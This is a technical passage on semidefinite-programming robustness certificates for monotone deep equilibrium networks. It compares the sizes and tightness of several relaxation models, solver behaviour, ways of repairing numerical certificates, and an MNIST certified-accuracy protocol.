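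If another component uses the network's scores, the ellipsoid can also serve as the input region for a further analysis. It enters the next program as the inequality 1 − ‖Qξ + b‖² ≥ 0, which needs only one multiplier. Hu and colleagues use this to follow a controlled system through time. In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 32 units steers a simulated quadrotor, starting from a small ellipsoid of initial states. Each program computes a set that encloses the states reachable 0.1 seconds later, and this set becomes the input region for the next program. After ten steps, the enclosing sets are enough to prove that the quadrotor reaches its target region within one second while respecting its position and speed limits.

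The over-approximation at each step also carries into the next, so the sets must be tight or the horizon short. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) replaces the semidefinite program of *Reach-SDP* with a linear one to handle larger problems, and improves the results further by splitting the input set.

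## Comparing the models by tightness, variables and matrix sizes

Chen and colleagues compare the sizes of their three models in a table and rank their tightness by experiment. The table is easy to misread because its variable counts do not all measure the same thing. Most of each matrix comes from the pixels, and much of that part can be removed without changing the bound. Part of the tightness ranking also has a short proof.

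### The published sizes

The formulas in the table are for a network with p0 inputs, p hidden units and K classes. The numbers in brackets are for the MNIST network, where p0 = 784, p = 87 and K = 10.

| | Variables | Rows of the largest PSD matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness Model | p0 + p (871) | 1 + p0 + p (872) |
| Lipschitz Model | 2p0 + 4p + 2K (1,936) | 1 + 2p0 + 4p + 2K (1,937) |
| Ellipsoid Model | p0 + 3p + K + K² (1,155) | 1 + p0 + p (872) |

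For the Robustness and Lipschitz Models, we count the variables of the polynomial problem before relaxation. The Robustness Model has x with 784 entries and z with 87. The Lipschitz Model also has t with 784 entries, s, y and r with 87 each, and v and w with ten each. The relaxation replaces these variables with a moment matrix that has one row for each of their entries and one for the constant. This matrix has 380,628 distinct entries in the Robustness Model and 1,876,953 in the Lipschitz Model.

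The table's variable count for the Ellipsoid Model covers the unknowns of the semidefinite program: 784 multipliers for the ball, 261 for the hidden units, 10 entries of b and 100 of Q. The vectors x and z are not unknowns, because the containment identity has to hold for all x and z. The count applies to the L-infinity ball, since the L2 ball needs only one multiplier instead of 784. It is slightly too high, because Q is symmetric and has only 55 free entries. The table's matrix size is too low, because the Schur complement adds K rows, for a total of 882.

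We can compare the models on the same basis by counting the unknowns in each model's dual program. These are one multiplier per constraint, plus either the bound or the free entries of Q and b.

| | Unknowns, L2 | Unknowns, L-infinity | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness Model, one rival class | 263 | 1,046 | 872 |
| Ellipsoid Model | 327 | 1,110 | 882 |
| Lipschitz Model | 1,051 | 2,626 | 1,937 |
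| Λ-LMI | 88 | 871 | 871 |

The Λ-LMI is the linear matrix inequality of Revay and colleagues, with one weight per hidden unit on the diagonal of Λ. It has no row for the constant because it involves only the differences between two inputs and between their equilibria. The L-infinity version bounds a single score gap and replaces the number ρ with 784 weights, one per pixel.

Counted this way, the Ellipsoid Model has only 64 more unknowns and ten more rows than the Robustness Model, and a single program covers all nine rival classes. The figures for the Lipschitz Model include the redundant constraints from the supplement. That model can be reduced to 1,840 rows, because the corrected condition on v does not need w, and substituting r = Wᵀy + Cᵀv eliminates r. The substitution cannot loosen the bound, since it is equivalent to multiplying that equation by every variable.

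### Larger images

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so p0 = 3,072. If the network still had 87 hidden units, the Robustness Model would need 3,160 rows, the Ellipsoid Model 3,170 and the Lipschitz Model 6,513. The Robustness Model stays below Mosek's limit of about 5,000 rows with up to 1,926 hidden units. The Lipschitz Model exceeds the limit with any number of hidden units, because x and t alone need 6,144 rows.

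Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou (2021) are less optimistic about general-purpose solvers. In *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization*, they write that most of these solvers cannot handle problems on a regular computer when the matrices have more than a few hundred rows and there are more than a few thousand constraints. Chen and colleagues solved all three models for MNIST on a laptop, so the lower figure is not a hard limit. But it suggests that cutting a matrix from 872 rows to fewer than 200 is worth some effort, and this is easy for the L2 ball.

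### Splitting the matrix for the L-infinity ball

Of the 380,628 distinct entries in the moment matrix of the Robustness Model, 306,936 stand for products of two different pixels. These entries matter only because the whole matrix has to be PSD. They don't appear in the other constraints or in the objective. The ball constraints contain the squares of single pixels, the ReLU equations contain products of a hidden unit with a pixel or with another hidden unit, and the objective contains only z.

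Zheng and colleagues review the theory for matrices of this kind. Each matrix has a graph with one vertex per row and an edge wherever the objective or a constraint uses the corresponding entry. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more vertices has a chord, an edge between two vertices that are not neighbours in the cycle. A clique is a set of vertices that are all linked to one another, and it is maximal if no other vertex can join it. Grone and co-workers proved in 1984 that, for a chordal graph, the unused entries can be filled in to make the whole matrix PSD if and only if the submatrix for each maximal clique is PSD.

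In the Robustness Model, the constant and the hidden units are all linked to one another and to every pixel, but no two pixels are linked. The graph is chordal because every cycle of four or more vertices contains two non-pixel vertices that are not adjacent in the cycle, and these are joined by an edge. Each maximal clique consists of one pixel, the constant and all the hidden units. The 872-row matrix therefore splits into 784 overlapping blocks with p + 2 = 89 rows each.

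For this graph, thinking of moment matrices as lists of averages shows why the theorem holds. If every block is PSD and all blocks agree on the averages involving only z, then each block describes how one pixel varies with z. We can fill in the missing averages of x_i·x_k by taking the best linear prediction of each pixel from z and assuming that the prediction errors of different pixels are uncorrelated. The completed matrix is PSD because it also lists the averages of a random vector. No constraint involves the new entries, so the bound is unchanged.

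However, the overlaps add many entries and equations. Two blocks share 88 rows, which contain 3,916 distinct entries, leaving only 89 entries in each block outside the overlap. The 784 blocks store 3.14 million entries in total, eight times as many as the original matrix, and need 3.07 million equations to make the shared entries agree. According to Zheng and colleagues, the memory that a classical interior-point solver needs grows with the square of the number of equations. A dense matrix with 3.07 million rows and columns would take up about 75 terabytes.

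A compromise is to put several pixels in each block. Using one block for each row of the image gives 28 blocks with 116 rows each and about 106,000 equations, while putting half the image in each block gives two blocks with 480 rows each and 3,916 equations. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) uses COSMO, a first-order solver that merges cliques automatically. Zheng and colleagues explain that first-order methods can keep a separate copy of each block and still need little computation per iteration.

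That work and *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (2022), which splits the matrix of DeepSDP, both concern feedforward networks. The layers in these networks also help to split the matrix, because a unit's ReLU equation involves only its own layer and the one before. In a fully connected monDEQ, W links all the hidden units, so only the pixels can be separated. Chen and colleagues use the full matrix and mention sparse polynomial optimisation only as future work on convolutional monDEQs, where W is large but has many zeros.

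Whether the matrix splits into smaller blocks depends on which constraints the program contains. Slope restrictions preserve the split because they multiply differences of hidden units by pixels, but never two pixels together. The constraints r_i·r_j ≥ 0 prevent it because each r_i contains a weighted sum of all the pixels, so their products multiply pairs of pixels. Such a constraint tightened the bound in the earlier example on a square, so leaving these constraints out keeps the blocks small but can loosen the relaxation.

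It also works only at order 1. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* uses a sparse version of the Lasserre hierarchy, which divides the variables into subsets and requires each constraint to use variables from only one subset. In a fully connected monDEQ, every ReLU equation contains all 784 pixels. This causes no problem at order 1, because the equation only adds up entries from different blocks. At order 2, the hierarchy also multiplies the equation by the variables, which brings back the products of different pixels.

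### Rotating the pixels for the L2 ball

The L2 ball allows a reduction without overlaps. For example, suppose a unit receives 3x1 + 4x2 from two pixels, with x in a ball of radius 1 around zero. Moving x perpendicular to (3, 4) uses up some of the radius but does not change what the unit receives. A single coordinate h along (3, 4), with |h| ≤ 1, can therefore replace the two pixels, and the unit then receives 5h.

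In general, the rows of U span a space of at most p dimensions. Split x − x0 into a part in this space and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part does not change Ux, so setting it to zero leaves the equilibrium unchanged and can only bring x closer to x0. If the columns of V are p perpendicular directions of length 1 that cover the space, the remaining inputs have the form x = x0 + Vh, and the certification problem becomes

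z = ReLU(Wz + UVh + Ux0 + u), ‖h‖ ≤ ε

Here h has 87 entries instead of 784, so the moment matrix has 1 + 2p = 175 rows and 15,400 distinct entries, about 4% of the original number. The relaxation gives the same bound, because every permitted moment matrix for h and z gives one for x and z through x = x0 + Vh, and projecting x − x0 onto the columns of V gives one in the other direction.

The same idea already reduced the Λ-LMI to 174 rows. It also applies to the Lipschitz Model, where the vector t appears only in Ut and in ‖t‖ ≤ 1. The next table gives the number of rows for the MNIST network. For the L-infinity ball, it gives the number of rows in the largest block when each block contains at most one pixel.

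| | Full matrix | L2, after rotation | L-infinity, largest block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness Model | 872 | 175 | 89 |
| Ellipsoid Model | 882 | 185 | 89 |
| Lipschitz Model | 1,937 | 543 | 369 |
| Λ-LMI | 871 | 174 | 88 |

The reduced sizes do not depend on the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 network with 87 hidden units would have the same numbers in the last two columns, but about four times as many blocks. The 5,000-row limit would then no longer rule out the Lipschitz Model. The rotation requires fewer hidden units than inputs, a condition that a convolutional monDEQ may not meet. It also does not work for the L-infinity ball, which is a cube and, unlike the Euclidean ball, can change when rotated.

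Rotation can be used at every order of the hierarchy and with the constraints r_i·r_j ≥ 0. For 87 hidden units, it reduces the order-2 matrix from 380,628 rows to 15,400. With at most 49 hidden units, the matrix would have fewer than 5,000 rows, whatever the size of the image. But at 49 units it would still involve 4.2 million distinct products of variables, so meeting the 5,000-row limit would probably not be enough to make order 2 practical.

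### Why the Robustness Model is at least as tight as the Ellipsoid Model

In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the Ellipsoid Model never certifies more images than the Robustness Model. It cannot do so when both use the same constraints (numerical error aside), because any certificate from the Ellipsoid Model yields one for the Robustness Model.

Suppose that Q and b satisfy the containment identity. For a rival class i, let a = e_i − e_y again, and write

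ω = QF(x) + b, ℓ = ‖Q⁻¹a‖, n = Q⁻¹a/ℓ

The vector n has length 1. The ellipsoid's bound on the gap is δ_i = ℓ − aᵀQ⁻¹b, and the gap itself is ℓnᵀω − aᵀQ⁻¹b. Their difference is ℓ(1 − nᵀω), which one can rewrite as

δ_i − gap = (ℓ/2)‖ω − n‖² + (ℓ/2)(1 − ‖ω‖²)

The first term is a sum of squares. The containment identity expresses 1 − ‖ω‖² as a sum of squares plus multiples of the constraints. Substituting it gives a certificate of exactly the form that the Robustness Model searches for, with λ = δ_i and all the multipliers scaled by ℓ/2. The Robustness Model looks for the smallest such λ, so its bound is at most δ_i. (The general result behind this step is the S-lemma, which guarantees a suitable multiplier whenever one quadratic inequality implies another. Here the multiplier is simply ℓ/2.)

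The proof applies to every ellipsoid that satisfies the identity, including the one with the smallest volume. Is the loss due to the ellipsoidal shape or to minimising the volume? Take a certificate of the Robustness Model for some λ and add a small multiple η of the identity for any admissible ellipsoid. The result proves that

λ − gap + η(1 − ‖ω‖²) ≥ 0

for all reachable outputs, and the score vectors that satisfy this inequality again form an ellipsoid. As η shrinks, this ellipsoid becomes enormous and its boundary near the reachable outputs becomes almost flat. The largest gap on it tends to λ. For any one rival class, some admissible ellipsoid therefore comes as close to the Robustness Model's bound as desired, and the whole difference comes from choosing the one with the smallest volume.

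The two models should be compared under equal constraints. In the earlier example with two identical units, the Ellipsoid Model with slope restrictions is tighter than the Robustness Model without them, so slope restrictions added to one model should also be added to the other.

### Why the Robustness Model is at least as tight as the Λ-LMI

The Robustness Model already implies the closed-form Lipschitz bound, which follows from comparing any equilibrium z with the equilibrium z0 at x0. Making this comparison separately for each unit also gives the Λ-LMI bound.

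Let r = z − q, where q is again the vector that enters the ReLU, and let r0 be its value at x0. Write Δz for z − z0, and likewise for the other vectors. The Λ-LMI relies on the inequality Δz_j(Δq_j − Δz_j) ≥ 0 for each unit. Since Δq − Δz = −(r − r0) and z0_j·r0_j = 0, multiplying out gives

Δz_j(Δq_j − Δz_j) = −z_j·r_j + r0_j·z_j + z0_j·r_j

The right side combines the ReLU equation, with multiplier −1, and the inequalities z_j ≥ 0 and r_j ≥ 0, with non-negative multipliers r0_j and z0_j.

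Now apply the Λ-LMI to one score gap by replacing C with the row C_i − C_y, and let d = (C_i − C_y)Δz be the change in the gap. For some γ and Λ, the Λ-LMI states that

γ‖Δx‖² − d²/γ − 2ΔzᵀΛ(Δq − Δz)

is non-negative for all Δx and Δz. A non-negative quadratic form is a sum of squares. Call this one S. On the L2 ball, the Λ-LMI bounds the change in the gap by γε, and the following line proves the same bound within the Robustness Model:

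γε − d = (d − γε)²/(2γε) + (1/(2ε))[γ(ε² − ‖Δx‖²) + S + 2ΔzᵀΛ(Δq − Δz)]

On the right side, the first term and S are sums of squares, γ(ε² − ‖Δx‖²) is a multiple of the ball constraint, and the last term is a combination of the ReLU constraints. The Robustness Model's bound is therefore never larger. The same argument works for the L-infinity version of the Λ-LMI, with each pixel's weight as the multiplier of that pixel's constraint.

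The two bounds can be equal. In the example with W = −I on the square, the L-infinity version of the Λ-LMI reaches its best value with both hidden-unit weights equal to 0.854 and pixel weights of 1.030 and 0.427. The bound is the square root of the sum of the pixel weights, 1.207, which equals the Shor bound. At the centre of that square, z0 and r0 are both zero, so the comparison with z0 uses the inequalities z_j ≥ 0 and r_j ≥ 0 with multiplier zero. Allowing other multipliers does not improve the bound.

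The difference can be large for units that are clearly inactive at x0. For example, a single neuron z = ReLU(x) with x0 = −1 and ε = 0.5 outputs zero throughout the interval. The Robustness Model bounds the output by 0.0625, while the Λ-LMI's bound is 0.5 because it must also cover the neuron's slope of 1 for positive inputs. The Ellipsoid Model also gives 0.5, although it uses x0, because the shortest interval its identity permits is from −0.5 to 0.5.

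For the L2 ball, the tighter Robustness Model needs only one more matrix row after rotation, 175 instead of 174, and 175 more unknowns. The larger computational burden is that it needs a new program for every input and rival class. Because it is at least as tight as the Λ-LMI, one can run the Λ-LMI first and use the Robustness Model only on the inputs left uncertified, without losing any certificate. The shared version of the Λ-LMI, which bounds all the scores at once, is just as safe a first step, because with the √2 criterion it never certifies an input that the single-gap version would miss.

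### Where the ordering stops

The Ellipsoid Model is always at least as tight as the Λ-LMI in volume, but not always in its bounds on the score gaps. If the Λ-LMI for all the scores gives an L2 bound γ, the ball of radius γε around F(x0) satisfies the containment identity, so the smallest ellipsoid has at most the volume of this ball. But in the earlier example where the reachable scores fill a rectangle, the Ellipsoid Model fails on an input that the Λ-LMI for a single gap certifies. With Λ = diag(4/7, 4) and pixel weights 56 and 8, the Λ-LMI limits the change in the gap to √64 = 8. The gap at the centre is −9, so it stays at or below −1, and the input is certified.

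The published Lipschitz Model is harder to place. Its relaxation lacks the inequalities y_j(r_j − y_j) ≥ 0, where y and r are now the vectors from that model. With them, and with the correct condition on v, its L2 bound is never above that of the Λ-LMI for all the scores. To see this, let λ_j be the diagonal entries of Λ and consider

tᵀUᵀy ≤ (γ/2)(‖t‖² + ‖v‖²) − Σ y_j(r_j − y_j)/λ_j

Once we substitute r = Wᵀy + Cᵀv, this inequality holds for all t, v and y exactly when Λ and γ satisfy the Λ-LMI. The lengths of t and v are at most 1 and the sum is non-negative, so the right side is at most γ. This argument does not depend on the region S, and the remaining constraints of the Lipschitz Model can only lower the bound.

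A Lipschitz bound can be tighter than the Robustness Model's bound. On the square with W = −I, the gradient of z1 + z2 is (1, 0) where both units are active and (1/2, 1/2) or (1/2, −1/2) where only one is. The absolute values of its entries add up to 1 in each case, so the exact L-infinity Lipschitz constant of z1 + z2 is 1. Since z1 + z2 is zero at the centre, this constant bounds it by 1 on the square, which is the true maximum, whereas the Robustness Model gives 1.207. An exact Lipschitz constant is rarely available for a network with 87 hidden units, but a sufficiently tight relaxation of it could certify inputs that the order-1 Robustness Model cannot.

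## Solving the program and checking that the answer is a proof

Counting rows and unknowns shows which program is smaller, but not how long it takes to solve or whether the answer is a proof. A numerical solver works only to within a tolerance, so its answer may not satisfy the certificate's conditions exactly, as a proof requires.

### What an interior-point solver does

Mosek, the solver that Chen and colleagues use, relies on an interior-point method, which keeps its matrix strictly inside the set of PSD matrices and moves in steps towards the boundary, where the optimum lies. For the earlier program, which maximises t such that [[1, t], [t, 4]] is PSD, the solver adds μ log(4 − t²) to the objective, where 4 − t² is the determinant of the matrix. This term falls to minus infinity at the boundary. The t that maximises the new objective is 1.9025 for μ = 0.1 and 1.9900 for μ = 0.01, and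 it tends to the true maximum of 2 as μ shrinks. Each μ also yields a matrix for the dual program that proves the upper bound 4/t, which is 2.1025 for μ = 0.1 and 2.0100 for μ = 0.01. The optimum lies between the primal and dual values, and the solver stops when they are close enough.

In a large program, there is no formula for the best matrix at a given μ, so the solver replaces the optimality conditions with linear equations, solves them, and moves as far as it can without leaving the interior. Then it lowers μ and repeats, usually a few dozen times. If the matrix has n rows and the program has m constraints, the equations reduce to a dense system with m rows. Filling in that system takes up to about mn³ + m²n² operations, solving it takes about m³, and storing it takes m² numbers. For the L-infinity ball, doubling the number of pixels and hidden units doubles both n and m, which multiplies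 the work by up to 16.

How one passes the program to the solver matters as much as the program's size. The Robustness Model for the L-infinity ball has 1,046 constraints, including the one that fixes the corner entry of the moment matrix at 1, so the dense system takes up less than 9 megabytes. If the modelling software instead treats each of the 380,628 matrix entries as an unknown, the system has that many rows and takes up 1.2 terabytes. The often-quoted growth rates for interior-point methods, n⁶ for time and n⁴ for memory, apply to this second case.

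### Running times

Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. The last column extends their times to 100 images.

| | Programs | Reported time | 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness Model | up to 9 per image | about 150 s each, 1,350 s per image | 37.5 hours |
| Ellipsoid Model | 1 per image | about 500 s per image | 13.9 hours |
| Lipschitz Model, L2 | 1 in total | 1,757 s | 29 minutes |
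| Lipschitz Model, L-infinity | 1 in total | 1,899 s | 32 minutes |

The Lipschitz Model takes less total time than the Ellipsoid Model from the fourth image on. It takes less than the Robustness Model from the second image on if the Robustness Model solves all nine programs for each image. If every image instead failed on its first program, at 150 seconds each, the Lipschitz Model would take less total time only from the 12th image for the L2 norm and the 13th for L-infinity. But the closed-form bound with the √2 criterion certifies at least as many images without a solver.

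The Ellipsoid Model takes more than three times as long to solve as one Robustness program, although it has only ten more rows. Software may explain part of the difference, since Chen and colleagues wrote the Ellipsoid Model in CVX for Matlab and the other two models in JuMP for Julia. Its objective is also harder to optimize, because log det Q is not linear.

The Robustness Model needs nine programs, one for each rival class. For feedforward networks, *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) uses a single program instead. It adds one variable per rival class, equal to 1 for the class with the largest gap and 0 for the others, and relaxes the products of these variables with the hidden units. On a CIFAR-100 network, which has 100 classes, the single program took 2,091 seconds per image, while separate programs took 92,776 seconds on the one image tested.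 Results were mixed on MNIST, which has ten classes. On the larger of two networks, the single program was faster than separate programs and certified 71 images instead of 56. On the smaller one, it took 5,896 seconds instead of 3,699 and certified 25 images instead of 41. An older layer-by-layer method with separate programs also certified 56 and 41 images, in 906 and 559 seconds. For a monDEQ with ten classes, the new variables would add only nine rows, but the constraints that tighten the relaxation of their products need bounds on the hidden units.

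### Solvers that never store the matrix

In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) avoid the dense linear system by working only with the dual. They start from any multipliers with the right signs and form the matrix that has to be PSD. If its smallest eigenvalue is negative, they add a penalty to the bound to compensate. The penalty is finite because they know in advance an interval that contains each activation. Every such choice of multipliers therefore gives a valid bound, and the solver lowers the bound step by step using only first derivatives.

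Each step requires the eigenvector for the matrix's smallest eigenvalue. The Lanczos algorithm approximates it by multiplying the matrix by a series of vectors, and each multiplication takes about as much work as a forward and a backward pass through the network. The algorithm never stores the matrix, so memory use grows only linearly with the number of activations.

On a convolutional MNIST network with about 10,000 activations, this method certified 87.8% of test images at an L-infinity radius of 0.1. A linear program certified 0.4%, and 95.2% were still classified correctly under a PGD attack. An instance took up to three hours on a GPU. On small networks, the bounds were only slightly worse than those from Mosek. But the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD widened with network size. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 20,000 activations, the method certified 32.8% of images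 at a radius of 2/255, while 64.0% were still classified correctly under attack.

This dual method seems more applicable to monDEQs than Chen and colleagues suggest. They call it promising but say that it does not apply directly, because computing subgradients involves solving fixed-point equations. However, the method treats x and z as independent variables and never evaluates the network, so z_j(z_j − q_j) can be differentiated with multiplications by W, U and their transposes, without solving for an equilibrium. The layer-by-layer calculation of the activation intervals does not work for monDEQs, but on an L2 ball the closed-form Lipschitz bound can provide intervals for z instead.

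Low-rank methods also save memory, by writing the moment matrix as VVᵀ, where V has only a few columns. This makes the matrix PSD automatically, but the problem becomes non-convex. Chiu and Zhang use this factorisation for feedforward networks in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022), and report that it almost closes the gap to exact certification when combined with bound propagation. VVᵀ alone gives only a primal value, so a proof still needs dual multipliers. Boyer and colleagues, who also use Mosek, expect further gains from low-rank solvers for GPUs. *SDP-CROWN* avoids a general semidefinite solver by building the relaxation into bound propagation, which again relies on a sequence of layers.

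### Turning the output into a bound

A solver reports a primal and a dual value, and neither is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the score gap. The primal value approaches the relaxation's optimum from below, like the 1.9900 in the small example. The dual value is an upper bound only if the multipliers satisfy their conditions exactly, but solvers accept small violations. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, by Ueda and colleagues, describes a case in which Mosek's solution violated the equality constraints by about 10⁻⁵, and notes that Mosek's settings can allow negative eigenvalues.

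For the Robustness Model, the repair takes four steps:

1. Set every multiplier that should be non-negative but came out negative to zero.
2. Compute the Gram matrix G from λ and the multipliers, so that the identity holds exactly.
3. Find a number θ ≥ 0 such that no eigenvalue of G is below −θ.
4. Find an upper limit H on 1 + ‖x‖² + ‖z‖² over the ball, and use λ + θH as the bound.

The last step works because G + θI is PSD. Therefore, at any equilibrium, vᵀGv is at least −θ‖v‖², which is at least −θH, so the gap cannot exceed λ + θH.

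Take the earlier neuron t = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 3, whose true maximum is 3. Suppose that the solver returns the correct multipliers, ¼ for the interval and −⅓ for the ReLU equation, but λ = 2.99. Then

G = [[2.24, −0.25, −0.5], [−0.25, 0.25, −1/6], [−0.5, −1/6, 1/3]]

and its smallest eigenvalue is about −0.000528. The largest value of 1 + x² + t² is 19, so the repaired bound is 2.99 + 19 · 0.000528 ≈ 3.00004. If the score gap is t − 2.995, the unrepaired value gives −0.005 and a false certificate, since the input x = 3 has a gap of 0.005. The repaired bound is positive and correctly refuses the certificate.

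If the block of G corresponding to x and z is positive definite, we can instead avoid H by keeping the multipliers and raising λ until G is PSD. This requires solving one linear system. In the example, it gives exactly 3.

On MNIST, the squared length of a normalised image averages about 784, so an eigenvalue of −10⁻⁶ would add about 0.0008 to the correction for the pixels, plus a share for z. Using x − x0 and z − z0 as the variables makes H much smaller. For an L-infinity radius of 0.01, the pixels then contribute at most 0.83 to H instead of hundreds. Chen and colleagues mention no repair in their main text, but an error of this size would matter only for images whose bound is barely negative.

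The other two models need the same check. For the Ellipsoid Model, the scores must lie in a slightly larger ellipsoid, with √(1 + θH) in place of 1, and δ_i becomes √(1 + θH)·‖Q⁻¹a‖ − aᵀQ⁻¹b. For the Lipschitz Model, H must also cover t, s, v, y and r. An error there is more serious because the same constant applies to every image.

The eigenvalue calculation also introduces errors. Lanczos can only overestimate the smallest eigenvalue, so it may make θ too small. Dathathri and colleagues therefore use a full eigendecomposition for the final bound, which takes five minutes on a large convolutional network instead of 0.2 seconds. To rule out rounding errors as well, *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007) computes a rigorous lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue with interval arithmetic, in which every number has error bounds. Mathematicians go further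 when a semidefinite program is part of a theorem. *Three-point bounds for sphere packing* (2022) combines a high-precision solver with interval-type arithmetic to prove that an exact solution exists close to the numerical one.

### Programs without an interior

An interior-point solver may stall or return wrong values if the program is not strictly feasible, which is the case when every permitted moment matrix has a zero eigenvalue. Ueda and colleagues measured how close the programs for feedforward networks come to this by computing the largest value that the smallest eigenvalue of a permitted matrix can take. Their networks had 20 units per layer and used MNIST images reduced to 5 × 5 pixels, and the calculations used 512-bit numbers. The largest value averaged 2 · 10⁻⁵ for two layers and fell by a factor of 12 to 23 with every two added layers, reaching 4 · 10⁻⁹ for eight. The solver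 finished 18% of the problems at ten layers and none at 16.

One cause arises when a unit is inactive throughout the ball and the program includes its upper bound of zero as a quadratic constraint. The diagonal entry for z_j² must then be zero, so the matrix cannot be positive definite. Ueda and colleagues also prove that a unit with very small weights limits the smallest eigenvalue, but scaling up the weights hardly helped.

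Two of their five remedies worked on full-size MNIST images. At ten layers, the original program of Raghunathan and colleagues succeeded in 14% of cases. Allowing an error of 0.01 in each ReLU equation raised this to 100%, and so did dropping the bounds on the hidden units. At 16 layers, the original program always failed, while allowing errors succeeded in 24% of cases and dropping the bounds in 66%. Dropping the bounds barely loosened the results, but allowing errors loosened them noticeably. Overall, earlier methods failed on 41% of the problems, and the new ones solved 88% of those.

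Ueda and colleagues also report vanishing interiors in four networks from earlier verification research, three of which have only two layers. This claim is weaker because two of those three have positive values, 1.1 · 10⁻⁴ and 5 · 10⁻⁵, which are above the average for the two-layer networks that the solver handled with little difficulty. The test also covered only one instance per network, at ordinary precision.

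Is a single implicit layer exposed? The Robustness Model has no bounds on hidden units, so an inactive unit does no harm by itself. For the earlier inactive neuron, z = ReLU(x) with x0 = −1 and ε = 0.5, the matrix

[[1, −1, 0.02], [−1, 1.2, 0.01], [0.02, 0.01, 0.01]]

is positive definite and satisfies the ReLU equation, with slack in every inequality. Adding the constraint −z² ≥ 0 would remove it. It is better to delete such a unit than to add its bound.

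Strict feasibility always holds for a monDEQ in which every hidden unit receives at least one pixel directly. To construct a suitable matrix, let x vary randomly around x0, and let z vary by a small multiple of the resulting change in Ux, plus a little independent noise. If the multiple and the noise are small enough, this variation contributes a negative amount, −h_j, to the average of z_j(z_j − q_j). For that average to be zero, z_j and z_j − q_j must have positive means whose product is h_j. These means solve the equilibrium equation with ReLU(q_j) replaced by the smooth curve (q_j + √(q_j² + 4h_j))/2. The slope of that curve also lies between 0 and 1, so monotonicity still guarantees a solution.

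The interior can still be extremely thin. If a deep network is rewritten as a monDEQ, its later units receive no pixels directly, so variation in the input reaches them only through all the earlier units. A small radius also thins the interior. For an L2 radius of 0.1, which is 0.325 after normalisation, the average variance of a pixel is at most 0.00013. Using (x − x0)/ε as the variable removes the thinness caused by the small radius. In the Lipschitz Model, eliminating r by substitution also avoids a singular moment matrix, which multiplying the equation for r by every variable would force.

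### Exact equilibria and computed ones

Even a correct certificate applies only to the exact equilibrium, but a deployed network stops its solver early and classifies an approximation ẑ. The solver usually stops when the residual e = ẑ − ReLU(Wẑ + Ux + u) is small enough. This residual is zero at the equilibrium, but a small residual does not always mean that ẑ is close to the equilibrium.

Borisevich's 2026 preprint *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* is mainly about smooth activations such as tanh, but it includes a bound that also covers ReLU. If applying the layer once multiplies the distance between any two states by at most κ < 1, then ẑ lies within ‖e‖/(1 − κ) of the equilibrium. Borisevich stresses that e must include the rounding error from evaluating the layer, and that networks without this contraction property need another argument, such as monotonicity.

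For a monDEQ, monotonicity supplies one. Let z̃ = ReLU(Wẑ + Ux + u) be the result of applying the layer once more, and let d be its distance vector from the exact equilibrium. The slope inequality for the ReLU gives dᵀ(I − W)d ≤ dᵀWe, and therefore

‖d‖ ≤ ‖W‖‖e‖/m

If the network computes its scores from z̃, each gap is off by at most ‖C_i − C_y‖‖W‖‖e‖/m. The certificate covers the deployed network if every δ_i plus this bound is negative.

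In the two-unit network of Müller and colleagues, stopping at ẑ = (0.102, 0.052) leaves a residual of length 0.0198. By the bound, this point is within 0.0202 of the equilibrium, and its true distance is 0.0198. On the L-infinity ball of radius 0.05, the exact output is at least 0.0154, so the prediction is safe for any residual below about 0.0107, but this solver stopped before reaching that threshold.

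The tolerance has to hold at every input in the ball, including any that an attacker picks because the solver converges slowly on them. If the solver reaches its iteration limit with the residual still above the tolerance, the certificate does not cover the output, and the software should report a failure instead of returning it.

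## Measuring certified accuracy under L2 and L-infinity perturbations

A certificate covers a single input. To evaluate a whole network, one runs the verifier on many test inputs and reports the percentage it certifies. That percentage also depends on choices unrelated to the verifier, such as the test images and the units of the radius.

### The protocol

1. Fix the weights of the network and record how its training worked.
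2. Choose the test images before running any verifier, preferably at random, and use the same images for every method.
3. State the norm, the radius in raw pixel units, and whether perturbed pixels may leave the range from 0 to 1.
4. Classify each image. A misclassified image counts against both certified accuracy and attack accuracy.
5. Run the verifier on every correctly classified image. A non-negative bound, a solver failure and a timeout all count as "no certificate".
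6. Attack every correctly classified image within the same ball.
7. Report certified accuracy, attack accuracy, the undecided share (the difference between the two), and a confidence interval for each.

The certificates and attacks should be compared image by image. If an attack inside the ball succeeds on a certified image, the certificate is wrong. Comparing only the totals can miss such an error. For example, 24 certificates and 82 failed attacks look consistent even if the attack succeeded on one of the 24 certified images.

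The radius needs converting if the network normalises its input. Dividing the pixels by 0.3081, as the MNIST preprocessing does, turns raw radii of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 into 0.0325, 0.162 and 0.325 in either norm. (The preprocessing also subtracts 0.1307 from each pixel, which leaves distances unchanged.)

Building the normalisation into the weights avoids the conversion. U becomes U/0.3081, and u becomes u minus 0.1307/0.3081 times the row sums of the original U. The network then takes raw pixels and computes the same scores. This is especially useful for colour images, where each channel often has its own divisor, so an L2 ball in raw pixels becomes an ellipsoid after normalisation.

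### The MNIST experiment

Chen and colleagues tested one fully connected monDEQ with 87 hidden units and m = 20, using the training settings of Winston and Kolter. They ran their three models, the closed-form bound of Pabbaraju and colleagues, and a PGD attack from the Foolbox attack library on the first 100 MNIST test images. The radii are in raw pixel units.

| Norm and radius | Robustness Model | Ellipsoid Model | Lipschitz Model | Closed form | Attack accuracy |
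|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.1 | 99% | 99% | 91% | 91% | 99% |
| L-infinity, 0.01 | 99% | 92% | 24% | 0% | 99% |
| L-infinity, 0.05 | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
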